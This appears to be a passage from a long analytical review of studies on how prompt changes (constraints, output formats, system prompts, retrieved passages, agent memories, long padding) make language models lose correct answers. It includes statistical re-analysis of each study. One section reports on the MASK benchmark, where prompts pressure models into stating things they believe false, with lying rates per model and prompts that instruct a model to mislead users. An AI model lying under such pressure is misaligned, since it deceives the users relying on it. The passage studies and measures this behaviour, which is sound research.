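Adding constraints also makes the prompt longer, so Qi and colleagues checked whether length explained the losses. They had a language model paraphrase each mathematics problem to about the length of the version with constraints, without adding information. They tested six models on these paraphrases and describe the drop in performance as negligible.

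However, the drop from paraphrasing is large compared with the loss Qi and colleagues are trying to explain. The paraphrase adds nothing that should matter, so the loss it causes is a form of repeat-run loss. Qi and colleagues don't calculate the excess loss, but their figures allow it to be calculated by subtracting the paraphrase loss from the loss with constraints.

| Model | Lost with paraphrase | Lost with constraints | Excess loss | Share of loss that needs no constraint |
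|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 13.5% | 6.2 points | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 points | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 4.3% | 8.9% | 4.6 points | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.9 points | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8.0 points | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 8.7% | 4.2 points | 52% |
| **Average** | **5.4%** | **10.6%** | **5.2 points** | **51%** |

On average, about half of the loss appears when the prompt is paraphrased without any constraint. The results still support the main claim, because all six models lost more correct answers with constraints than with the paraphrase. The evidence is weakest for Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 71 of its 733 correct answers with constraints and 50 with the paraphrase. McNemar's z for this difference is at least 1.9, and it would be higher if many of the same answers were lost both times.

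The control combines the effects of rewording and chance. At temperature 0, repeating the original prompt would probably lose fewer answers than the paraphrase did, but how many fewer is unknown. Any paraphrase that accidentally changed a problem would also increase the control's loss and make the excess loss too small.

If much of the loss comes from changing the prompt at all, the first constraint should cause most of it, and the mathematics results fit this. The 15 smaller models lost an average of 13.0% of their correct mathematics answers with all five constraints, and 9.6% to 12.5% with just one, depending on its type. On code, the effects of the constraints accumulate. The same models lost 12.6% to 30.0% with one constraint and 36.1% with five.

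The length control covers only mathematics and doesn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude lost 3.3% of its correct mathematics answers with constraints, which is less than five of the six models in the table lost with the paraphrase. Its mathematics score is therefore not evidence that constraints hurt it. On code, its loss of 7.4% could also be partly chance, since repeat runs in the routing study described earlier changed 12.4% of coding results. GPT-4.1 mini's loss of 49% is far too large to be explained by chance.

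Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they attend too much to the constraints. They measured how strongly seven models drew on the constraint text while writing, and found higher values for failed answers than for successful ones. But the failed and successful answers responded to different problems, so harder problems could explain both the failures and the higher values.

### What SUSTAINSCORE can't detect

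The method takes constraints from the model's own correct answers, so it can't add them to tasks the model failed at first and can't detect gains on those tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 541 of the 1,200 multi-hop questions without constraints, then failed about 81 of those when constraints were added. If it had solved 81 of the other 659 (12%) with constraints, its overall accuracy would have stayed the same. An evaluator could look for such gains by taking constraints from a reference solution, although these might be harder for the model to meet than constraints from its own answer.

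Each model also has its own set of solved tasks, which limits comparisons between models. It is also unclear why five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-235B) have exactly the same baseline accuracy on code, 77.1%, or 242 of 314 tasks. A misprint is unlikely, because all five retention scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 242. For example, Claude's 92.6% is 224 of 242, and GPT-4.1 mini's 50.8% is 123 of 242.

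Faulty tests may have made the other 72 tasks impossible to pass. Two more models scored just below the resulting limit, with 239 and 241. Or the researchers may have used one list of solved tasks for all five models. If they also reused the constraints, four of the models received constraints based on another model's answers, which would defeat the purpose of the design. The published figures fit both explanations.

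### Asking for a particular format

Many system prompts tell the model to reply in a format that other software can read, such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labeled field. Researchers have reported since 2024 that such requests can lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect for JSON and three other formats, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download.

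Six of these open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format. The average fell by 4.2 points, but with the format request the models missed 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. If both figures cover the same mix of questions, about 15 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong and about 11 went from wrong to right. Some answers would have changed on a repeat run even without the format request, so the 24.1% overstates the harm from formatting.

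The request for a specific format itself seems to cause most of the loss. Blocking any word or symbol that would break the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.7%. Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to convert its answer to the format recovered most of the loss. Three newer models available only as online services, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had no average loss from the request alone.

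*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that the accuracy of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition mathematics problems when it was asked for JSON. The model missed 10 of the 128 problems it had answered correctly without that request (7.8%) and corrected 3 of its 5 errors. The drop could be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.09).

On 500 much harder problems, Opus's accuracy barely changed, at 28.8% without JSON and 28.6% with it. It lost 41 of its 144 correct answers, or 28.5%, but gained 40 others. The nearly equal losses and gains suggest that most of the changes were chance, which a repeat run could have tested. Conditional loss alone would make JSON seem far more damaging on these problems than on the easier ones.

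#### Answers cut off by a token limit

Fan's results include a real case of the token-limit problem described earlier for personas. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 88.7% when reasoning in ordinary text and 52.5% with a detailed JSON layout. The limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of the JSON replies. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens reduced that share to 2% and increased JSON accuracy to 84.0%.

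This changes how to interpret the study's main control, a prose prompt that asks for the same steps as the JSON layout without the format. Haiku scored 80.7% with that prompt and 52.5% with JSON, and Fan attributes the 28-point gap to the format. But with the higher limit, Haiku's JSON score is above its prose score, so there is no sign of a separate format effect once the replies have enough room. GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 28 points with JSON even though none of its replies reached the limit.

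Another result casts doubt on the claim that stronger models handle JSON well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the detailed layout in one experiment, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated it later. Its scores with simpler layouts hardly changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the online service and keeps the original score, but a developer using the detailed layout after the drop would still have had far more wrong answers.

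### Losing an answer and withholding it

The scoring program sometimes marks a correct answer as lost. In one of the programming tasks from Qi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function that checks whether two intervals overlap, under the constraint that function or variable names should include the word "close". The model put the word in the function's name, although the task had specified a different name. The code was correct, but the test failed because it relied on the specified name. Such conflicts may explain why the smaller models lost 30% of their correct programs when given a single keyword constraint, more than with any other type of constraint.

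*Scientific Agents* (2026) tested system prompts describing a scientific profession against generic and mismatched prompts of similar length. The professional prompts didn't make completed answers more accurate. However, requests with long prompts of any kind were less likely to fail for technical reasons, so counting failed requests as wrong answers would have made long prompts appear to improve accuracy. Long prompts also made each successful answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive.

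A model may also state something false even though it answers correctly when asked directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each has a prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false claim, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief.

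A language model identifies the claim, if any, in each reply, and a program compares the claims and sorts each example into one of three groups. The response under pressure may match the tested model's belief, contradict it (which the researchers call a lie), or do neither, because the tested model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake therefore counts as honest but inaccurate. The automatic results agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases.

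Of the models in the main comparison, which are now old, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases were neither clearly honest nor lies. A score that combined false statements with evasions would not distinguish these cases from lies.

Asking the model for its belief several times reduces lucky answers, much like requiring several correct runs. But the honesty score still divides lies by all examples, including those without a consistent belief, where the model can't lie by definition. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more chances to lie. This may partly explain the finding that models trained with more computing power lied more. Dividing by only the examples with a consistent belief would remove this effect.

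The neutral questions don't apply to every system prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK, describes one group of examples where the system prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK skips the belief questions for these examples because the prompt already contains the answer. A false reply here reflects the instruction to mislead rather than a loss of knowledge.

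An evaluator can apply this approach to other system prompts by removing the pressure and asking again. When Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in the same conversation, its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Asking for honest answers in the prompt can also help. Adding a line that did so raised the honesty scores of two old Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

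### Real instructions compared with none

Research on system prompts often compares one prompt with another. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five prompts of increasing detail for writing code and found that more detail sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Even the shortest prompt described the model as a highly skilled code generator, so the results can't show what a system prompt does compared with none.

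Better evidence comes from coding agents. Many software projects include a file of instructions for them, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 real tasks with and without these files. Files written by the developers raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by the agents lowered it by 2 points (p = 0.37) and raised the cost by more than 20%. The study made only one attempt per condition, so we can't subtract the losses that would occur if the agents simply repeated the tasks under the same conditions.

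In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) had agents attempt each task three times in each condition. Claude Code succeeded in 25 of 45 attempts with a context file in its system prompt and 24 without it. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 29 of 51 attempts with the file and 30 without it. Most tasks were solved on every attempt or on none, so few could show an effect in either direction. Khatri estimated by simulation that the study would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

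In Khatri's simulation, with 17 tasks and a 15-point effect, going from three attempts to ten raises the chance of detection from 13% to 58%. This contradicts Khatri's conclusion that extra attempts barely help.

An instruction can be useful without changing the success rate. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time, although these results come from only five tasks.

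*Signal or Noise?* (2026) adds a control with irrelevant text. It tested web development "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task. Adding a skill lowered Claude Sonnet's score by 4.2 points, but an irrelevant block of the same length lowered it by 3.3, so the skill's content accounts for only 0.9 points, which is not significant. For two other models, the skill's content lowered scores but the irrelevant text did almost no harm. Shortening the instructions would help Sonnet, while the other two models need different instructions.

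Using no system prompt isn't always a neutral baseline. In a 50-sample test reported in *One Battle After Another* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions less well without a system prompt that explained the task, while Llama 4 did better without it. Removing a prompt can remove information the model needs, so evaluators should keep the task's rules in both conditions.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested seven systems on nine benchmarks through both their chat interface and the API, the direct connection that developers use. All seven scored lower in the chat interface, by an average of 3.4 points. A company's system prompt may cause part of this gap, but a chat product can also differ from the API in its tools and settings. Only the company can easily measure the prompt's effect by changing only the prompt.

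### One line in Claude Code's system prompt

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a line that the company added to its coding agent's system prompt to make replies shorter. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic released the change on April 16.

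While investigating user complaints about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic tested the effect of individual lines in its system prompt by removing them and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One line lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it from the prompt on April 20. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt.

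Removing one line at a time is a matched control, so it is better evidence than the complaints. Those began in early March and may partly reflect two earlier changes, to the model's reasoning effort and its memory of past reasoning, that had also made the product worse. But the 3% figure may be too high, because Anthropic tested several lines on several evaluations and reports the drop that stood out. Choosing the worst result exaggerates the harm, as it does with personas. Both models showed the same drop, so chance is a less likely explanation, although any quirk in the evaluation's questions would affect both.

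The account omits the number of questions and how many answers changed in each direction. If the 3% is a net change in accuracy, the line could have changed a larger share of answers from correct to incorrect.

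## Retrieved passages and stored memories

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Developers do this to correct answers the model would otherwise get wrong, so a retrieved passage often should change the answer to a factual question, unlike a system prompt instruction about reply length. A model that ignored every passage would keep its correct answers, apart from any lost by chance, but would correct no errors. Its conditional loss would be very low even though retrieval had achieved nothing, so evaluators need to report conditional gain as well.

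### The no-degradation rate

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 1,891 questions with and without retrieved passages. The questions include 1,500 with short answers, 200 from customer support that need longer answers, and 191 scientific claims to check. They varied the search method, the number of passages (from 5 to 100) and the order of the passages, so each question has 36 versions with passages. The no-degradation rate is the share of these versions, across all questions, on which a model scores at least as well as it did without passages.

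All 11 models scored above 75% on this measure and on two related ones, which test the effects of adding more passages and of reordering them. Cao and colleagues conclude that models are generally robust to retrieval, though less so when they write long answers.

"At least as well" includes questions that the model gets wrong both times. If answers are simply right or wrong, a model can only do worse by losing a correct answer, so

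no-degradation rate = 1 − A × L,

where A is accuracy without passages and L is the conditional loss. This flatters weak models, as an example with 1,000 questions shows.

| Model | Right without passages | Lost with passages | Conditional loss | No-degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 80 | 40% | 92% |
| Strong | 900 | 90 | 10% | 91% |

The weak model loses four times as large a share of its correct answers but gets the higher rate. Even if it lost all 200 correct answers, its rate would still be 80%. A model with 60% baseline accuracy could have a rate of 75% despite losing 42% of its correct answers. Readers who know the baseline accuracy, A, can calculate the conditional loss by subtracting the rate from one and dividing the result by A.

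Cao and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong can have perfect robustness. They therefore also multiply the average of their three measures by the model's accuracy. This lowers the scores of weak models, but a low score could then mean either that the model lost correct answers or that it had few to begin with.

The no-degradation rate has a different problem on the customer-support questions, which Cao and colleagues graded by the share of two-word sequences in a reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Two separately written answers rarely get exactly the same grade, so even if the passages had no effect, the answer written with them would score lower about half the time, and the no-degradation rate would be about 50%. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the poor result on long answers to this kind of variation, but they ran each version only once, so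 they can't say how much.

Chance may also explain some of the improvement they expect from better robustness. For each question, they kept the model's best answer across all numbers and orders of passages. Accuracy rose by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Qwen3-4B, which they describe as the result of perfect robustness. But keeping the best answer gives the model up to 18 attempts at each question per search method. If each attempt worked like a fresh run, the model in the 600/200/200 example would solve nearly all its borderline questions at least once and appear to improve from 70% to 80%.

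In another test, the models could decide whether to search. GPT-5 searched for only 33% of the questions, yet its robustness fell. When it didn't search, it received no passages, only a prompt that described the search tool. Cao and colleagues suspect that this description changed its answers. If so, this is another case where an irrelevant change to the prompt caused losses.

They also added the model's own earlier answer to the prompt, next to the passages. Most models became slightly more robust, but best accuracy fell for every model outside the Claude family. Llama 3.3 70B stayed robust while its accuracy dropped sharply. Reminding a model of its first answer can preserve correct answers, but also errors that the passages would have corrected.

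### Retention and correction by relevance

In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) report both retention, which they call "correctness retention", and conditional gain, which they call "correction rate". They tested 11 models on questions about images of food, traditions and other cultural subjects from around the world, with five retrieved passages per question. Another model rated how relevant the passages were to the image, the question and the correct answer.

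When the average relevance score was below 2.0, models kept only 40% to 60% of their previously correct answers. With highly relevant passages, they kept 95% to 100% and corrected 80% to 90% of their errors.

Poor passages are especially harmful to a model that already knows most of the answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 74.3% of the questions in one of the two datasets correctly without retrieval. The accuracy identity implies that its conditional gain must then be 2.9 times its conditional loss to keep its accuracy the same. If it were equally accurate without retrieval on the questions with poor passages, 60% retention would lower its accuracy on them even if it corrected every error.

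The passages may not have caused all the losses at low relevance. A search is more likely to fail on an obscure dish or custom, where the model is also more likely to be guessing. Some of the losses may therefore be regression to the mean. Measuring the repeat-run loss at each level of relevance would test this.

The larger models, such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, tended to retain the most correct answers and often corrected the fewest errors. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on what they already know, so poor passages mislead them less and good ones help them less. This may be true, but scoring each model on a different set of questions would produce the same pattern, because a larger model's correct answers include fewer lucky guesses and its remaining errors are probably on harder questions. Scoring the models on questions they all originally answered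 correctly, and on those they all originally missed, would show how much of the difference remains.

### False passages and irrelevant ones

A passage can be unhelpful because it is false or because it is about something else. Havaldar and Santus (2026) tested the two separately in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*. They asked six models multiple-choice questions about the industry, founding year, headquarters and key people of 2,135 public companies. For each question, they took the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on a company linked to one of the wrong options. They left that company's name in place for the irrelevant version and replaced it with the name of the company in the question for the false version, which described Apple, for instance, as a pharmaceutical company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey.

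The irrelevant passage is a matched control for the false one because only the name differs. Part of the paper describes a different method, in which the researchers changed a single fact in the company's own paragraph, but the worked example about Apple fits the first method. The table gives the conditional loss for two of the models. Havaldar and Santus grouped the stock indices by the model's accuracy without a passage, and the ranges cover those groups.

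| Question about | GPT-5, false passage | GPT-5, irrelevant passage | Claude Sonnet 4, false passage | Claude Sonnet 4, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 59–68% | 0–2% | 76–87% | 64–80% |
| Industry | 53–67% | 0–4% | 86–95% | 14–35% |
| Key people | 32–50% | 1–20% | 15–66% | 44–75% |

On founding years, GPT-5's loss was 58 to 67 points higher when the false facts were about the company in the question than when they were about another company. For Claude, the difference was only 1 to 14 points. GPT-5 mostly kept its correct answers when the text was about another company, while Claude lost most of its correct answers in both cases. On key people, Claude lost at least as many answers with the irrelevant passage as with the false one in six of seven groups. A score that combined the two kinds of passage would hide this difference between the models.

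The study ran Claude at temperature 1.0 without repeat runs, but chance can't explain losses this large. If Claude answered the questions again without passages, the share of its correct answers that became wrong couldn't exceed one minus its baseline accuracy. In the group where Claude knew about 76% of the founding years, chance could therefore account for a loss of at most about 24%, but Claude lost 64% of its correct answers when given irrelevant passages. These passages were harder to ignore than most that a search retrieves by mistake, because each described a company whose founding year was one of the wrong options.

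Havaldar and Santus also tested correct passages and concluded that these help most where the model already knows a lot. Their detailed results don't support this and may contain a mistake. On industry questions, adding the correct passage changed each of the six models' accuracy by no more than about one point in every group. This would happen if the researchers had accidentally tabulated the answers given without passages. On founding years, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 13% to 40% with passages that contained the correct year, which is close to guessing among four options. The study is therefore useful for measuring losses but not gains.

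#### One model can keep and correct

The same small Llama model used correct passages almost perfectly in another test. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) turned questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, into short reference articles that contained the answers. It then altered the articles in different ways and tested five models on 700 questions. One kind of alteration presented a wrong option as the correct answer. The last column shows the range of conditional losses possible given the accuracies.

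| Model | No passages | Accurate passages | False passages | Possible loss with false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 5% to 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 35% to 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 40% to 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100% | 29.9% | 64% to 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 36% to 100% |

Every model corrected at least 95% of its errors when given accurate passages. When given false ones, Opus 4.6 lost at most a third of its correct answers and Qwen lost at least 64%, although Qwen had answered more questions correctly without passages. So a model can accept corrections without accepting false statements equally often, and the pattern in M4-RAG isn't a fixed trade-off. Opus may have had an advantage because another Claude model wrote the altered articles, but Sonnet 4 would have had the same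 advantage, and it lost far more answers.

Yang, Ma and Du also report that false or contradictory articles overturned 25% to 72% of answers. Their baseline is the model's answers when given accurate passages, so these figures include the loss of answers it had learned only from those passages, as well as answers it already knew.

The study's test of irrelevant text seems to have failed. The researchers replaced the content of some articles with filler meant to be on the same topic but uninformative, and found that it did little harm. But Llama scored 89% to 97% with this filler, compared with 42% without passages. The filler must often have still contained the answer, so the result doesn't show that irrelevant passages are harmless.

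### A better retriever can lose useful passages

Developers can also lose correct answers when they improve the search. *RAGFlip* compares BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, with three newer retrievers that use neural networks. BM25 placed at least one relevant passage in its top ten for 6,484 of 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. BGE, one of the newer retrievers, did so for 7,088. That total includes 747 questions where BM25 had failed, but BGE missed 143 where BM25 had succeeded.

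For comparison, slightly changing one of BM25's settings lost relevant passages for only 9 questions, so not every change to the search causes such large losses.

The study then tested whether losing the passages made answers worse. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each affected question once with BM25's ten passages and once with those from the replacement retriever. As a control, it did the same for an equal number of questions where both retrievers had found a relevant passage.

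| Replacement | Answers that got worse, relevant passages lost | Answers that got worse, control | Correct answers lost, relevant passages lost | Correct answers lost, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 16.8% of 143 | 6.3% of 143 | 24 of 24 | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| E5 | 21.2% of 156 | 1.3% of 156 | 33 of 35 | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| SPLADE | 15.2% of 125 | 7.2% of 125 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 32 (28%) |

On the affected questions, nearly all the answers the model had got right with BM25's passages became wrong. The first two columns of percentages make this loss look small because the model had already answered 78% to 84% of these questions wrongly with BM25's passages. Subtracting the control leaves an excess loss of about 69 points for BGE, 90 for E5 and 67 for SPLADE. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only 20 to 44 correct answers.

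Some control questions had probably lost a passage that the model needed, because replacing the retriever changes the other passages even when a relevant one remains. HotpotQA questions usually need several passages, but the study counts a search as successful if it finds just one. When the study required every needed passage, the replacements lost between 12% and 17% of BM25's successes, up from about 2%.

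Questions that kept at least one relevant passage may account for most of the answers lost in the upgrade. BGE kept such a passage for 6,341 questions. If 6.3% of those answers got worse, as in the control, about 400 would be lost, compared with 24 among the 143 questions that lost all their relevant passages. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from nine cases to thousands of questions, but a developer who checked only those 143 questions could miss most of the lost answers.

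The experiment also doesn't show whether the upgrade improved answers overall, because the model didn't answer the 747 questions for which BGE found new passages, where most gains should appear. In the control group, 14 answers improved with BGE and 9 got worse.

Combining the old and new rankings can reduce the losses, though it sometimes lowers the net gain too. A standard method that favors passages ranked highly by both retrievers cut BGE's losses on HotpotQA from 143 questions to 24 and raised its net gain from 604 to 677. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it cut the losses from 97 to 23, but the net gain fell from 1,177 to 873. A developer might accept that smaller gain to protect existing users, but probably not when launching a new product.

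### Memories from earlier tasks

An agent can store text from one task and retrieve it in another. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such memories affect later answers. Each memory was the text of a web page an agent had visited. The model gpt-oss-120b answered questions with four unrelated memories in its prompt, then answered them again with the tested memory added.

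The researchers paired each of 60 memories with three kinds of question: questions whose answer was in the memory, questions of the same type whose answer was not, and random questions from the same collection. The random pairs show the effect of adding a memory chosen without regard to the question.

| Question paired with the memory | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy without, then with memory |
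|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the memory | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 50 of 123 (40.7%) | 11.5%, then 46.0% |
| Same type, answer not in the memory | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 10 of 125 (8.0%) | 14.4%, then 17.1% |
| Random | 26 of 179 (14.5%) | 82 of 693 (11.8%) | 20.5%, then 26.9% |

Relevant memories corrected 29 points more errors than random ones, and there is no sign that they caused more losses. But the evidence on losses is weak. The model could answer only 16 of the relevant questions without the memory, so the study could reliably detect only a loss rate of 44% or more. Questions that depend on a stored memory are usually ones the model can't answer alone, so they are better suited to measuring gains than losses. To measure losses, researchers would need to add relevant memories to questions that the model already answers correctly.

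Random memories raised accuracy by 6.4 points even though they overturned a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, because the model started with almost four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. For a model that started at 80% accuracy, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 9 points.

A random memory is a better control here than a repeat run, which never changed the score on any of the 1,157 pairs within one session. It is still imperfect, because some random memories contained the answer's wording, and these corrected more errors than the others (15.5% against 10.1%). Yang, Yan and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length.

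Baseline answers also have to come from the same session as the answers they are compared with. When the researchers resent the same 1,124 requests a day later, 82 of the scores changed. An evaluator who compared new answers with the previous day's baseline could mistake those changes for effects of the memory.

Storing a summary instead of the full page removed most of the benefit. On questions whose answer was on the page, the full text gave an advantage of 32 points over questions of the same type, while the summary gave 6. The model wrote the summaries without access to the later questions and left out the answer about 82% of the time. Padding the prompts to the same length didn't close the gap, so the missing content is a more likely cause than length. Conditional loss would probably not reveal this fault, since a summary without the answer may do no more harm than a random memory.

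### When the model should change its answer

Replacing a model's own answer with the passage's makes sense when the passage is more likely to be right. Let a be the chance that the model's answer is right and r the chance that the passage is. If their errors are independent, the passage alone is right with probability r(1 − a), and the model alone is right with probability a(1 − r). The first probability is larger whenever r is greater than a. So when the two disagree and one is right, the better choice is the source that is usually more reliable on that kind of question.

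Suppose a model knows the answers to 900 of 1,000 questions, and a document store gives the right answer to 99% of the questions the model knows and 99% of those it doesn't.

| Policy | Correct answers with this store | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Loss if every passage is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 900 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Always follow the passage | 990 | 9 of 900 (1%) | 99 of 100 | 100% |

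Following the passages is clearly better with this store, but it gets the worst possible result on a test where every passage is false. Such tests show how a model behaves when retrieval returns false passages. To estimate how many correct answers users would lose, an evaluator also needs to know how often retrieval does this.

This makes GPT-5's losses in the company study look more reasonable. Without a passage, it could give at least 93% of the founding years correctly, so following a passage made sense only if such passages are right even more often, as Wikipedia's may well be. But the false passages also contained clues that they were unreliable. A careful reader who saw Apple described as a drug maker would ignore the founding date in that paragraph too. A model can do better than either policy in the table if it weighs such evidence in each passage against its confidence in its own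 answer.

The scoring may also be wrong when facts have changed. Suppose a company moves its headquarters after a model's training ends. Without retrieval, the model names the old city, and an old answer key marks this as correct. With a recent article in the prompt, the model names the new city, and the evaluator records a lost answer. If the evaluator scores both answers against current facts, the same change counts as a corrected error.

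Cao and colleagues retrieved passages from a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia for Natural Questions, which dates from 2019, so some answers counted as losses in their no-degradation rate may be correct updates. Anugraha and colleagues chose their April 2025 copy partly to match the age of their questions.

The passage may also be the outdated source. Yang, Ma and Du meant their false articles to represent old pages that nobody has removed, among other errors. But in most of their tests, the model saw only one kind of altered article and had no accurate version to compare it with. When the search could draw on every version, Qwen3-32B scored 81.6% instead of 29.9%, even though about 79% of the retrieved text was altered. Part of that recovery came from alterations that left the answer intact. A more direct test of outdated facts would give the model a dated old article and a dated new one,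 and count how often it answered from the new one.

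## Long inputs and earlier conversation

Adding text to a prompt can make a model miss questions it previously answered correctly, for at least three reasons. The model may fail to find the evidence among the other material, be misled by that material, or reason less well simply because the prompt is long. A fall in accuracy at longer lengths doesn't show which of these is responsible. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from material in the prompt, most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. The tasks differ between the two groups, though, and those with long documents may be harder for other reasons. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a related benchmark that uses real-life material, concludes that input length alone doesn't determine how difficult a task is.

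To isolate length, an evaluator can keep each question and its evidence the same and add only padding. Scoring only the questions that the model answered correctly at the short length removes those it could never solve. Scoring only those where it still finds the evidence at the long length removes failures of search. If f is the share of the baseline-correct set for which the model still finds the evidence, then

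conditional loss = f × (loss where it finds the evidence) + (1 − f) × (loss where it doesn't).

Only the loss on questions where the model finds the evidence shows whether it fails even with that evidence. But these questions are selected by how the model does after the padding is added, so the set differs at each length and probably gets easier as the input grows. The evaluator should therefore report f as well.

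### Same evidence, more padding

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) built such a test from four tasks. In one, the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. The others are grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), MMLU questions and programming problems (HumanEval). The basic prompt gives the evidence, then padding, then the question. The main padding was Paul Graham's essays. Other versions used whitespace, moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, or masked the padding so that the model couldn't read it and only the distance between the evidence and the question remained.

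In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only an exact match. With 7,500 tokens of essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the addition task fell from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell only from 100% to 92%. The table shows how many points its accuracy fell with each kind of padding.

| Padding | Addition, 7,500 tokens | Addition, 30,000 tokens | MMLU, 7,500 tokens | MMLU, 30,000 tokens |
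|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays after the evidence | 59 | 85 | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Whitespace after the evidence | 8 | 48 | 15.9 | 20.2 |
| Masked text after the evidence | 35 | 50 | 15.9 | 21.1 |
| Whitespace before the evidence | 8 | 20 | 12.1 | 19.4 |

The whitespace is a same-length control for the essays. On the addition task, 7,500 tokens of it lowered the score by only 8 points, so most of the 59-point fall came from the essays' content. On MMLU, whitespace alone produced about three quarters of the fall. At 30,000 tokens, it lowered scores severely on both tasks, which supports the paper's claim that length alone can reduce performance. Moving the whitespace in front of the evidence more than halved the loss on the addition task, so the distance between evidence and question matters too.

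Oddly, masked text lowered scores more than whitespace did on the addition task at 7,500 tokens. Chance may explain some of this, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the whole-number percentages suggest that the test had about 100 questions.

#### What the averages can settle

The study compares average accuracy with average recitation. It doesn't report how many questions passed both filters and were then answered wrongly, but the averages narrow the possible range when scores are extreme. Out of every 100 addition questions, Llama answered 96 correctly without padding and recited 92 with 7,500 tokens of essays, so at least 88 passed both filters. It answered only 37 correctly with the essays, so it must have lost between 58% and 72% of the questions that passed.

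On MMLU with 30,000 tokens of essays added, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% while recitation stayed at 97%. The same calculation gives a loss of between 35% and 100%. These averages show that failed searches can't explain most of the drop, but they don't show how many correct answers the model lost.

A model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to use it when answering. Du and colleagues therefore also had Mistral 7B recite the evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing what it had recited. On GSM8K, adding 26,250 tokens of essays lowered its accuracy by 35.1 points when it answered directly and by 9.5 points when it answered from the short prompt. Mistral could usually find the evidence, and most of the loss disappeared once the essays were removed from the prompt.

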